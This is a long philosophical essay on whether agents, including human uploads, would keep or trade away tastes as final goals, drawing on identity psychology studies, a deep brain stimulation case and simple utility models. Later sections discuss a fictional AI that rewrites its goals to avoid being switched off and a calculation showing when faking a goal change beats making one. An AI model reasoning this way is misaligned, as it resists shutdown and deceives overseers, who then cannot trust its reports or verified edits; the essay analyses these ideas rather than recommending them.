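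If Ruth sees the forecast and accepts anyway, she may be hedonistic, or she may be a realistic agent who only ever wanted enjoyment and expects more of it from patterns than from forests. A swap that made her later wishes easy to satisfy but gave her no pleasure would distinguish the two. For instance, someone could replace her love of forests with a wish that there be infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid proved that there are, so the wish would always be satisfied, but she would feel nothing about it. A hedonistic Ruth would accept this swap because the outcome would fully satisfy her later values, while a realistic Ruth who wants enjoyment would refuse because she would lose her walks and get nothing she wants in return.

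A version of Marian's button would help with the remaining case. Suppose Ruth is warned that her love of forests will lapse overnight unless she presses a button. Pressing it has no downside, and she knows that the valley depends on her love of forests. If she wants the valley to survive whether or not she goes on caring, we should expect her to press the button. If she doesn't, she may want the valley to survive only while she cares about it, or she may not believe the warning.

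Ruth might press the button for the valley but not for her love of cake, so one test would not settle how she holds all her tastes. The edits in the tests would also have to be real, or she would have to believe they were, because what she says she would do may be a poor guide if she has never had to imagine wanting something else.

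## How people regard changes in their own tastes

Ruth and the taste pill are hypothetical, but psychologists have asked people how much of a person would be left after taking such a pill, how willing they would be to change themselves with drugs, and how much they expect their tastes to change anyway. Doctors have also described a man whose taste in music changed while they were stimulating his brain. None of these researchers asked people directly whether they want to keep a taste for its own sake, so the findings are mostly indirect evidence about final goals.

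### Moral traits and musical tastes

In one study from *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 209 Americans imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait from a person's mind and change nothing else. For each of 62 traits, they rated how much losing it would change the person, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). Losing the enjoyment of rock music averaged 29.3 per cent, about the same as forgetting how to play the piano and slightly less than losing short-sightedness. Losing empathy for other people's suffering averaged 64.3 per cent, and the moral traits as a group averaged 60.7 per cent.

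These are almost exactly the pills that Ruth and Gandhi have to consider, but the participants were judging how much a person would change, not whether anyone should refuse the pill. A trait can be central to who someone is and still be one he would be better off without. Many of the moral traits were vices. Participants thought that removing someone's kleptomania would change him by 55.3 per cent, and removing psychopathy by 73.6 per cent.

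The other four studies used different stories. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one version of what he loses, then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim lost nothing, 3.7 when he lost either all his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. Losing all his desires, including his tastes, seemed to change Jim less than losing his moral conscience.

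A further 118 people chose which traits would survive reincarnation and picked every moral trait more often than any personality trait, though the list included no tastes. Tastes scored higher when 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body. They agreed that a liking for rap music would move with the soul about as strongly as that a thief would still be a thief. In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after 40 years. On average, they judged that a new liking for classical music changed his true self by 35.6 per cent and that becoming cruel changed it by 70.6 per cent.

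All these cases were hypothetical. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* describes later work in which the same researchers tried to overcome this limitation and again concluded that moral traits such as kindness and loyalty matter most.

The participants were also judging someone other than themselves. Strohminger and Nichols point out that a person's desires and preferences might define her more to herself than to others. Ruth's friends mainly need to know whether they can still trust her, and might hardly notice that she no longer cares for beech woods, while Ruth might notice at once if the edit left her able to.

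In *The Aesthetic Self*, Fingerhut, Gomez-Lavin and colleagues (2021) asked each of 359 German adults to imagine one of ten dramatic changes in their own life and to rate whether they would still be the same person, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Going from liking only classical music to liking only pop averaged 3.81, which was not reliably different from the 3.63 for changes of religion or political party. Going from spicy food to mild food averaged only 2.48.

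The table compares the two teams' findings on music, food and morals. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because the scales and questions differ between rows.

| Story and scale | Music | Food | Moral traits or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strohminger and Nichols: pill removes a trait (0–100) | Enjoying rock: 29.3 | Enjoying a favourite food: 28.4 | 60.7 |
| Strohminger and Nichols: trait moves with the soul (1–7) | Liking rap: 4.67 | Liking coffee: 3.81 | 4.73 |
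| Strohminger and Nichols: friend after 40 years (0–100) | Liking classical: 35.6 | Liking vegetables: 26.9 | 62.3 |
| Fingerhut and colleagues: change in oneself (1–7) | Classical to pop: 3.81 | Spicy to mild: 2.48 | 3.63 |

The teams conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In three of the four rows, music ranks well above food, including two from the team that stressed morality. They disagree about how music compares with morals, but they asked about different moral changes. Fingerhut and colleagues used a change of party and a change of religion, and did not ask anyone to imagine becoming cruel or losing all sympathy for others. In the American pill study, religious piety scored lowest of the twelve moral traits. So a new taste in music could easily change someone as much as voting for a different party does, and still change her far less than losing her conscience would.

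Fingerhut and colleagues offer another explanation. In most earlier studies, participants rated many changes side by side, and music may look frivolous next to religion or politics. Someone who considers only the music may imagine the change more vividly. This could explain part of the difference, but each reader of Jim's story also considered a single change, and losing his conscience still had the largest effect. No version of that story had him lose only a taste, so it can't settle whether this explanation is right. Only 27 people considered the change from classical to pop, too few to show that it matters exactly as much as a moral change.

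The same researchers then tested other tastes. In a study with 364 new participants and six changes of musical genre, they found that moving from country to folk, which people hear as similar, affected identity less than moving between more distant genres such as punk and jazz. A third study, with 237 people, included paintings. Changes from traditional to abstract art averaged 4.12, compared with 2.83 for changes in food.

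Yet the same participants said that art mattered less to them than music or food. They apparently thought a new taste in painting would make them different people, even though they didn't much care about painting. A taste that someone barely cares about seems unlikely to be one of her important final goals. People may instead be imagining themselves turning into the sort of person who likes abstract art.

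In a fourth study, 305 people imagined coming to care about something they had previously ignored. The average ratings were 4.40 for gaining an interest in music, 4.60 for art and 4.65 for beauty, all higher than for taking up hiking or video games. Across the studies, people rated gaining an aesthetic interest as a bigger change to who they were than swapping one taste for another. This makes the ratings a questionable measure of what people would protect, because a man who has never cared about music might agree that loving it would make him a different person and still sign up for piano lessons.

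### Pills people would rather not take

People's willingness to take a pill that would change them is more direct evidence of how they regard changes in their tastes. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and mental traits. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

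According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), researchers had people rate how fundamental 19 traits are to personal identity. People rated reflexes the least fundamental and empathy and kindness the most. Musical ability was eighth lowest, just above concentration, but the list had no item for musical taste. Ability is a poor substitute for taste because a tone-deaf person can still love opera.

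Gandhi is protecting a goal, but people who don't want to alter their kindness may not be, since these pills would have increased the trait. If a nurse wants her patients to be comfortable, that goal gives her no reason to refuse a pill that makes her kinder. If anything, it gives her a reason to take the pill, since she would probably look after them better. So goal-content integrity can't explain her reluctance unless she also has some goal about herself. Mind Hacks reports that the worry people mentioned most was about authenticity, which does sound like a preference about what kind of person to be.

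Riis and colleagues found that when a slogan described the drug as *enabling* who people were rather than *enhancing* it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to improve less fundamental ones. The slogan may have changed what they expected the drug to do. But if they expected the same effects either way, their reluctance depended on whether the change would feel like their own. A company that wanted Ruth to give up forests for the sea might have more success if it told her that its pill would release her natural love of wild places.

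Their participants who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but no more willing to take it themselves. At least for these drugs, people seem to have had reasons for declining that had little to do with whether taking them was wrong. Someone might similarly refuse a taste pill while seeing nothing immoral in it. With the murder pill, by contrast, moral disapproval of killing makes it hard to tell why Gandhi refuses.

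### Expecting to like the same things

People may also leave their tastes unprotected because they don't expect to lose them. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 7,130 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show. Participants named their favourite kinds of music, food and holiday, their favourite hobby and best friend. Half of them, chosen at random, said which of the five had changed over the past ten years, and the other half predicted which would change over the next ten.

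The researchers then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared 30-year-olds looking forward with 40-year-olds looking back over the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50. Because the researchers counted all five answers together, the result doesn't show how often musical taste had changed.

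Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may think well of their present preferences and dislike the idea of losing them, or they may find change hard to imagine and therefore think it unlikely. Only the first would suggest that people are attached to their tastes. Under the second, a person can't picture herself listening to anything else, but might not mind if she did.

In a smaller study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. One group would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other group would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play in the coming week. The researchers concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now.

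Paying more to see a current favourite band in the future than to see an old favourite now is a mistake if the ticket is only a means to an enjoyable evening. A fan who wants to go only if she still likes the band has a conditional desire in Parfit's sense, so she should allow for the chance that her taste will change. But the old favourite may also be less attractive because its fans have already seen it several times, or because the singer is past his best. A few of the more generous fans might also want to attend even if they no longer like the band. We can't tell from the prices alone which fans had these reasons and which misjudged how their tastes would change.

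The comparison of predictions and memories has a statistical problem. Psychological Statistics (2013) explains an objection by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, which is that the change in a person's best prediction is different from the amount of change she should expect. Suppose that Anna scores 4 on a personality scale and is equally likely to score 3 or 5 in ten years. If she has to name one number, 4 is a sensible choice, so she seems to predict no change. Yet she is certain to move by one point. If c is her present score and X is her future score, then

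|E[X] − c| ≤ E[|X − c|].

The left side is the change in her average forecast, and the right side is the average size of the change. A group of people like Anna would seem to have the illusion even though they had all judged their chances perfectly.

If each of Anna's five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing, she should expect two of them to change. But if she is asked about each one separately, she may answer "the same" five times, because that is the likelier outcome for each, and so appear to expect no change at all.

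Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoid this problem in another study, where they asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, over ten years. Anna could answer "quite a lot" without knowing in which direction, and people still predicted less change than older participants reported. The objection also applies less to the concert prices, because a buyer who is unsure that she will still care can offer less. But the general question wasn't about tastes, and the concert study was small.

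Another difficulty is that people may misremember how much they have changed. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) said the effect would be easier to believe with data on how much people had actually changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one such comparison, with 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Their scores had changed by about as much as the participants in the new research remembered changing, and by more than those participants predicted they would change. This supports people's memories of their personalities, but for tastes the researchers assumed, reasonably, that most people can remember their former favourite band.

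Later disputes have mostly been about satisfaction with life. In 2019, Harris and Busseri found that most American adults in a long-running survey had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) objected that averages can hide change, since one person's rise cancels another's fall. Busseri and Harris (2020) answered that the two teams had reached different conclusions because one analysed the direction of each change and the other only its size. According to The Psychologist, Haas and Omura found in data from about 5,000 middle-aged people that Japanese and American participants differed in how far they showed the end of history illusion. But their questions were about health, money, work and family, so we still don't know whether the difference extends to music.

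If people do underestimate how much their tastes will change, their calm about the future is weak evidence of whether they hold those tastes as final goals. The argument for protecting a goal depends on foreseeing its loss. Ruth might care deeply about the valley and do nothing to keep caring because it never occurs to her that she could stop.

### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

A taste can also change without anyone planning it. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a Dutch patient who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard scale of the disorder's severity had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to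 8 (mild), and his anxiety and depression had nearly gone.

Music had never been very important to him. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and above all the Rolling Stones, and his tastes had not changed for decades. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else and did not tire of it. He particularly liked the fuller voice of the older Cash.

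Mr B. seems to have been pleased with the change. He called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version of himself, and said that Cash's songs made him feel even better than the treatment already did. When he listened to his favourites, he walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. Mantione and colleagues considered whether he had merely acquired a new compulsion, but he felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort when he could not listen.

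Sometimes the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off. Mr B. then ignored Johnny Cash, apparently without realising it, and returned to the songs he had played for 40 years. This makes it much more likely that the stimulation was sustaining his new taste, and that he hadn't simply discovered a singer he liked. But the effect on his taste may have been indirect. The stimulation had also made him confident and calm, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that the songs may have suited his new self-image. If his old anxiety came back when the battery ran out, the heroic songs may no longer have suited him.

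Mr B. doesn't seem to have missed either kind of music when his taste changed, which is what we should expect if he wanted each kind only while he enjoyed it. But music hadn't mattered much to him before, so he may be a poor guide to people who care more about it. He had also agreed to an operation for a terrible illness, and the new taste came with a large improvement in his life, so it would be surprising if he had complained about losing the Rolling Stones. The case report doesn't record what he would have chosen if he could have had the same relief and kept his old favourites.

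### An experiment with two kinds of pill

To find out how people regard changes in their tastes, we would need to offer them such changes. A participant could name a taste and a moral concern that matter about equally to her, such as choral music and the welfare of farm animals. One pill would replace her love of choral music with a love of jazz, and another would replace her concern for farm animals with a concern for adult literacy. The researchers would ask her the smallest payment she would accept to take each pill.

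Helen should get three versions of the offer. The first would promise nothing about how she will feel. The second would add the earlier guarantee that her life would be as enjoyable after the pill as before it. The third would also provide a trust that supports choirs, or farm animals, as well as she would have. Finally, she should put a price on a pill that only changes which shoe she puts on first, to show how much she dislikes having her mind edited at all.

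Suppose that, for the choral music pill, she asks for $1,000 with no promises, $400 with the guarantee of enjoyment and $350 with the trust as well. For the shoe pill she asks for $50. We could then divide her original price roughly as follows:

- $600 for the risk of enjoying life less.
- $50 for what choirs would lose.
- $50 for the unpleasantness of any edit.
- $300 for something else, such as wanting to remain a person who loves choral music.

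Her prices for the farm animal pill might follow a different pattern, such as $1,000 with no promises, $950 with the guarantee of enjoyment, and $150 with both the guarantee and the trust. In that case, most of her concern would be for the animals, which would support the view that the murder pill and the typical taste pill differ in what the person wants. If her prices for the two pills fell in the same way, the view that tastes are protected like any other final goal would be more plausible, at least for tastes as strong as hers.

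Some participants should be offered only one kind of pill, in case choral music seems trivial next to animal suffering. Everyone should say whether they believed the guarantees, because a person who expects to be miserable without choirs isn't considering the offer as described. Some should first learn how often people's favourite music changes over ten years without any pill. If that makes them ask for less, part of their original price came from assuming the taste would otherwise have lasted.

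After setting her prices, Helen could rate how much each pill would make her a different person. This would show whether identity ratings predict what people want to keep, which neither Strohminger and Nichols nor Fingerhut and colleagues tested. The experiment could also include people who want to acquire a taste, as Callard's music student does. They might accept, or even pay for, a pill that changes them a lot.

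Helen's answers would still be about imaginary pills, but patients like Mr B. could say more because they have lived with both tastes. While his stimulator is on, someone could ask how much money he would want to go back to preferring the Rolling Stones if his symptoms stayed away, then ask the reverse question the next time the battery runs down. If he asked for a lot both times, he would be defending his present taste, as Omohundro's argument predicts for a final goal. If he asked for almost nothing both times, he would probably be content with either taste.

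## Costs and bargains that could make an agent give up a taste

A taste can be a final goal even if the agent would give it up for a price. Ruth may sincerely want her valley to survive and still give up that wish for a large enough sum, because the money would do so much for everything else she cares about. We can use the forest figures to calculate how large the sum would have to be.

### The price of a love of forests

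While Ruth loves the valley, she spends 90 of her 100 units on her other aims and 10 on the valley, for a score of 31.6. Without that love she would spend everything on her other aims, and she would need 111.1 units to score 31.6 by her present values. If a property developer wants her to stop defending the valley, an offer of more than 11.1 extra units should therefore persuade her to delete the love. The proof that deletion gains nothing doesn't rule this out, because the developer gives her the extra units only if she makes the edit.

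To get a general rule, let k be the weight of her other aims, s the weight of forests and R her resources. Her best plan divides R between other aims and forests in the ratio k² to s², which scores √(R(k² + s²)). If she deletes the taste and receives a payment P, she scores k√(R + P). Setting the two equal and squaring both sides gives

P/R = (s/k)².

The price, as a share of her resources, is the square of the taste's weight divided by the weight of her other aims. The weight of her other aims is 3 throughout the table.

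| Weight of forests | Units she spends on forests | Payment that buys the taste |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Halving the strength of a taste cuts the compensation needed to give it up to a quarter. So the argument protects weak tastes, but a small offer is enough to make an agent give one up. The exact figures depend on the square roots in Ruth's function. If she multiplied her values together instead of adding them, no offer would be enough, because her score without forests would stay at zero.

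The price also falls as she gets poorer. If Ruth had only 10 units, she would give up her love of forests for 1.1 more. Similarly, Omohundro (2013) remarks in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. He adds that a defeated military system would rather accept changes that preserve some of its goals than be destroyed, and that a criminal one might agree to "rehabilitation" to avoid prison. He considers such situations rare.

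A marketer would have little reason to remove Ruth's love of forests, though. Suppose he wants her to care about promoting his shoes as much as she now cares about forests. If he adds this goal to her existing ones, she needs 10 extra units, which she will spend on the shoes while dividing the rest 90 to 10 as before. If he replaces her love of forests with the new goal, she needs 23.5 extra units to be no worse off by her present values, and she will spend only 12.3 units of her total on the shoes. Removing her love of forests mainly makes sense for someone who wants her to stop defending them, or who can't trust her while she loves them.

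Ruth could also put 10 units into a trust for forests before the edit. If the trust spent the money as well as she would have, she would still score 31.6 afterwards, and any payment would leave her better off. A developer who wanted the valley would presumably make her agree not to do this.

The developer could save money by buying Ruth's love in instalments, much as someone buys Gandhi's pacifism in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Ruth would accept 2.5 units to halve the strength of her love. She would then sell the other half for 2.8, so the developer would pay 5.3 units instead of 11.1. If he bought it in twenty equal steps, he would pay about half a unit in total, as long as Ruth never looked beyond the next offer.

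Some people may also give weight to the values they expect to have later. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait they call mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to her current worldview and how much to the one she anticipates. This does not change Ruth's price for a simple deletion, because she scores a plan that spends nothing on forests the same with or without the love. It does matter if the buyer replaces the love with something else. Her present self scores the exchange for cheap patterns at 30, but her later self would score it at 40. If she gave her later self more than about 16 per cent of the weight, she would make that exchange without payment.

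### Winning trust

Ruth's love of forests might also make other people distrust her. In Bostrom's example of social signalling, an agent misses out on good deals because potential partners doubt it will keep its word. It may then make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let the partners verify the change. Suppose the owners of a timber fund would like Ruth to manage their money, but fear she will spare trees she ought to sell. She could promise not to, but they know she will still want the trees to stand once she controls the fund.

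*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a fictional AI with the same problem. It wants only to make paperclips, and its programmers are afraid of it because they have discovered that it raised itself to roughly human intelligence. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, expecting to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity to its utility function, and by the time it could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

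The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a change is. But it shows how an agent that judges by its present goals, as the original argument requires, can still decide to change them. Miller and his co-authors think this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can observe at least part of its utility function.

If the owners of the timber fund looked only at results, Ruth could keep her love of forests and manage the fund as if she didn't have it. She would earn the same salary and could go back to saving trees when she left. Acting as if she had changed would work as well as changing, unless the owners could read her goals or needed to know what she would do when nobody could check.

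Ruth would do better still by pretending to have changed, if she could get away with it. The AI in the story considers this but decides the programmers would be too likely to catch it. Suppose the fund will pay Ruth 12 units to delete her love of forests. If she deletes it, she scores 31.7. If she fakes the deletion and secretly goes on spending a tenth of her money on forests, she scores 33.5. If the owners catch her, she loses the payment and another 30 units, and scores 26.5. Faking is therefore the better choice unless her chance of being caught is above about one in four. The owners can work this out too, so they have a reason to insist on an edit that is hard to fake.

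Once such edits exist, refusing one may count against Ruth. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that everyone would recognise as forcing the speaker to tell the truth. Someone who entered a business negotiation without casting it would look less trustworthy than if the spell had never existed. The owners of the fund might not mind Ruth's love of forests today, but might start to wonder about it once every other candidate has taken a verified taste pill.

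Ruth may be able to win trust by giving up only part of a taste. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could form lasting alliances by adopting part of each other's utility functions, so that one reduces the weight it gives to paperclips only because another increases it. They call this a "conservation of preferences". Suppose Ruth makes such an alliance with Tom, who has the same resources and loves the sea as much as she loves forests. Each now gives forests half the weight Ruth used to give them, and the sea half the weight Tom used to give it. Forests get 2.6 units from each of them, or 5.3 in total, down from the 10 that Ruth gave alone. The total weight on forests is the same, but spending has nearly halved because it depends on the square of the weight. Even so, Ruth has lost only 0.13 points by her original values. If the alliance brings each of them one extra unit, that more than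 makes up for the loss.

The danger is that she will judge the next bargain by her new goals. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals, and they agree because their shared values make the extra thumbtacks worth it. The AI that once wanted only paperclips has agreed to each change and now wants to get rid of them.

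The agent could have avoided this by including a clause in the first change that made it strongly averse to any later change that was worse by its original goals. If Ruth had such a clause, the developer's second instalment would rise from 2.8 units to 8.6, so he would have to give the full 11.1 after all. But an ally such as Tom might object to the clause if it made Ruth's new goals easier to undo, because he would want to be sure that her half of the love of the sea would last.

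### Wishes and threats

Other people may also have preferences about Ruth's tastes themselves. Bostrom notes that an agent could have reason to change its goals to satisfy such preferences, or to frustrate them. If Ruth's husband wants company at the opera, she can go with him without changing her tastes. If he wants her to love opera, she would have to learn to love it, but she could do that without giving up her love of forests. If he says he wishes she didn't love forests, he may only mean that she is away too many weekends, in which case she could stay home more often and keep the taste.

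Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. Suppose he will fell all 1,000 hectares of Ruth's woodland unless she stops loving forests. We assumed earlier that without that love she would sell half the land. If she cares only about how many hectares survive, her love of forests gives her a reason to give up that love, because saving 500 hectares is better than saving none.

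But if people know she would give in, they have more reason to threaten her. She could instead give herself a strong and visible aversion to yielding to blackmail. Miller and colleagues suggest that this would lead potential blackmailers to leave an AI alone. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar idea, that an agent could add a wish to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if doing so also hurts the agent, and then reveal that wish as a deterrent. In either case, Ruth would change her goals in order to protect the forests.

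Ruth could even make use of people who want to hurt her. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips of any colour and expects to meet enemies. It makes itself visibly hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make them to spite it. If Ruth had enough enemies, she could make herself hate birch trees so that her enemies would plant them.

### Tastes that are expensive to keep

A taste takes up some of an upload's memory and processing. Bostrom expects an agent to discard part of its utility function if storing or using it takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. If keeping her love of forests used up 10 of Ruth's 100 units, her best plan for dividing the remaining 90 would score 30, the same as if she deleted the love. She should therefore delete it if keeping it would use up more than 10 units. This assumes she is sure to have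 forests to spend money on. If the chance were only 1 per cent, she should give up no more than about a tenth of a unit to keep the taste.

In the same talk, Omohundro called deletion to save storage "probably not so likely", and for uploads he is probably right. One taste must take up very little of a mind copied from a whole brain. It may also rely on the same parts of that mind as other things, such as Ruth's memories of childhood walks, in which case deleting it would free almost no storage. If storage did become expensive, she could archive the taste with instructions to restore it when a forest needed her help, preferably with someone else in charge of the archive.

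The tastes Ruth would be most at risk of losing are those that can never again affect what she does. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof either way, it can ignore half of its utility function, and would delete that half only to save memory. Similarly, if Ruth wanted to protect a particular elm wood and disease had killed every tree in it, her wish could no longer affect her choices, unless she thought that someone might one day restore the wood.

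An agent may also want to give up a taste because it hurts when it goes unsatisfied. A man might long to hear a singer perform live, years after the singer has died. If all he ever wanted was the enjoyment, removing the longing would bring relief and take away nothing he wants. Ruth's grief when a wood burns down is a harder case, because she wants both peace of mind and the survival of the woods. If the grief lowers her score by one point on the scale we have been using, the developer can pay her 4.2 units to give up her love of the woods, instead of 11.1. If it lowers her score by more than 1.6 points, she does better to delete the love even if nobody pays her.

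But deletion may not be the best way to stop the pain. If she can remove the grief and keep the wish for forests to survive, she gets the relief and the forests keep their 10 units. She should first check whether the grief is what makes her send the money. If Ruth would send only 2 units without it, she would score about 31.1 by her present values, which is better than deletion but worse than the 31.6 she would get if she kept up her payments. She might therefore want to arrange the payments in advance. She may also think that grief is the right response to a burned wood and want to keep it.

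### Deciding what counts as a forest

Even if nobody pays Ruth to give up her taste and keeping it has no drawbacks, learning more about the world could leave her unsure what the taste refers to. Goals depend on some way of describing the world, and a better description may leave out the things a goal was about. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It still has the goal, but it can't make plans until it has worked out what the goal means in the new terms.

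De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal and tests it on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the positions in between look the same. It then discovers there are five positions. The method matches each position in the new model with the one it most resembles in the old model, based on what the agent would see there and where each move would take it. If φ translates new descriptions into old ones and U is the agent's original utility function, the agent gives a new state x the score U(φ(x)), averaging if the translation is uncertain.

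In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two new ends with the two old ends, and the new middle position about equally with the two old positions nearest to it. The agent would therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most of us would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Suppose Ruth used to divide all land into forest and farmland, and now has a more detailed model that includes plantations. She could translate her taste into the new model by comparing each new category with the old ones. If a plantation resembles forest and farmland equally, she would count a hectare of it as half a hectare of forest, which seems reasonable. But this method compares only what she would observe and how things would respond to her actions, not how they are labeled. It would therefore score a simulated valley as highly as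 the real one if the two matched in these respects. If Ruth wants real trees, she would need another way to translate her taste.

An agent whose goal concerns only its own sensory inputs avoids the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. If Ruth wants only enjoyment, she just has to decide whether she likes being in a plantation, not whether it is a forest. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory for machines, because their builders want them to change the world and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes.

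Sometimes an agent learns that the thing its goal refers to doesn't exist. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven, and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. It might abandon the goal as incoherent. Similarly, Ruth might love forests that people have never touched, and then learn that people have been felling and replanting all of hers for thousands of years. She might give up the taste, or decide that what she loves is woodland that people have mostly left alone.

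Bostrom treats such cases as an agent restating its old goal in new terms, which needn't mean giving the goal up. But there may be more than one way to restate it, and other people may care which one Ruth chooses. A developer who didn't want to pay 11.1 units might try to persuade her that a car park with enough trees in planters is a kind of forest. Before agreeing, she could ask whether she would accept the same definition if it made forests more expensive to protect.

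## What uploads would probably do with inherited tastes

Ruth's story assumed that her love of forests survived copying intact, but Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the motives an upload inherits. He gives three ways to predict what a mind will want: knowing what its designers intended, knowing which human it came from, and working out which subgoals would serve almost any final goal. Goal-content integrity is one of those subgoals, so it helps predict what Ruth will do with her love of forests if she still has it, but not whether she still has it.

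Goal-content integrity would even protect a copying error. If the scan missed whatever made Ruth love forests, the upload would wake up indifferent to them, and by her new goals, restoring the love would be a waste of money. The human Ruth has a reason to prevent this before the scan. She could write down which valleys she would pay to save, and how much, then ask a friend to put the same questions to the upload and have the scan repeated if the answers differ. She should probably insist on this, because engineers would likely test an upload's memory and speech long before its feelings about forests. The upload might also remember decades of walks and want to be like the woman who enjoyed them. She would then ask for the love back herself, but only if that wish had survived the copying.

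### What changes after the scan

Being an upload would make Ruth's tastes easier to alter, though perhaps not as easy as the taste pill suggests. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers how competition would affect uploads, which he calls emulations. He expects that technicians could change their software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or different genes, and that most of these experiments would leave the upload mentally ill or less able to think. A pill that removes one liking and changes nothing else would probably come only after many failures.

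Uploads could test changes on copies, so the failures would happen to the copies. Shulman describes researchers trying different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies of one upload, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. Ruth could do something similar on a small scale by saving her present state, letting an edited copy live for a month, and looking at how it turned out. L. A. Paul's would-be vampire can't try the change on a copy first.

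Ruth can get the forecast that a realistic agent needs by asking the copy how much it now spends on the valley. If she asks whether it is happy with the edit, though, it will answer by its new tastes. A trial therefore makes the results of an edit much easier to predict, but Ruth still has to decide whose standards to judge them by.

It also creates someone with her own standards. A copy that has come to love the sea has a reason to keep that love, and so to resist deletion when the month is up. Ruth may have agreed to the deletion beforehand, but she did so before the edit changed her copy's tastes. Shulman notes that people disagree about how bad such a deletion would be. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly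 fewer thought that she dies. He suggests that, on views that stress psychological similarity, replacing an upload with last night's copy might be no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. This is less reassuring for an edited copy, because the edit has made her less like the original.

Uploads could also run at different speeds from the outside world. At a thousand times human speed, a three-month spring would last Ruth 250 years, and a real beech wood would appear motionless to her. Uploads in the novel *Permutation City*, known as Copies, have the opposite problem. Computing is so expensive that even the richest run seventeen times slower than real time (Farnell 2000, *Attempting Immortality*). An oak that needs 170 years to mature would take ten of a rich Copy's years, and she would have much less time to respond if a developer planned to fell it.

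In either case, Ruth would have to do most of her walking in simulated woods that run at her speed. A human who loves forests can enjoy them and look after them in the same place. An upload would enjoy forests mostly in simulation but look after them in the physical world, so Ruth may soon find out whether she cares about enjoying forests or looking after them.

### Walking in a simulated wood

If Ruth's taste is a final goal about the world, and the argument for goal-content integrity applies to it as to any other final goal, she will enjoy the simulated wood and keep paying for the valley, even if she never sees it again. We should expect her to refuse to have the taste deleted as long as her caring makes a difference to the trees.

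Ruth might, however, come to count some simulated trees as trees. Farnell contrasts the Copies in the novel, which imitate bodies without any underlying physics or biology, with artificial creatures whose designers supply only simple rules and a starting point, then let them evolve without control. A simulated wood could resemble either. The software might draw bark wherever Ruth happens to look, or every tree might grow from a seed, compete for light and fall on its neighbours whether or not she visits. If she loves forests for their wildness, the first wood would only be a pleasant place to walk, but she could reasonably want the second to exist for its own sake and object if someone switched it off while she was away.

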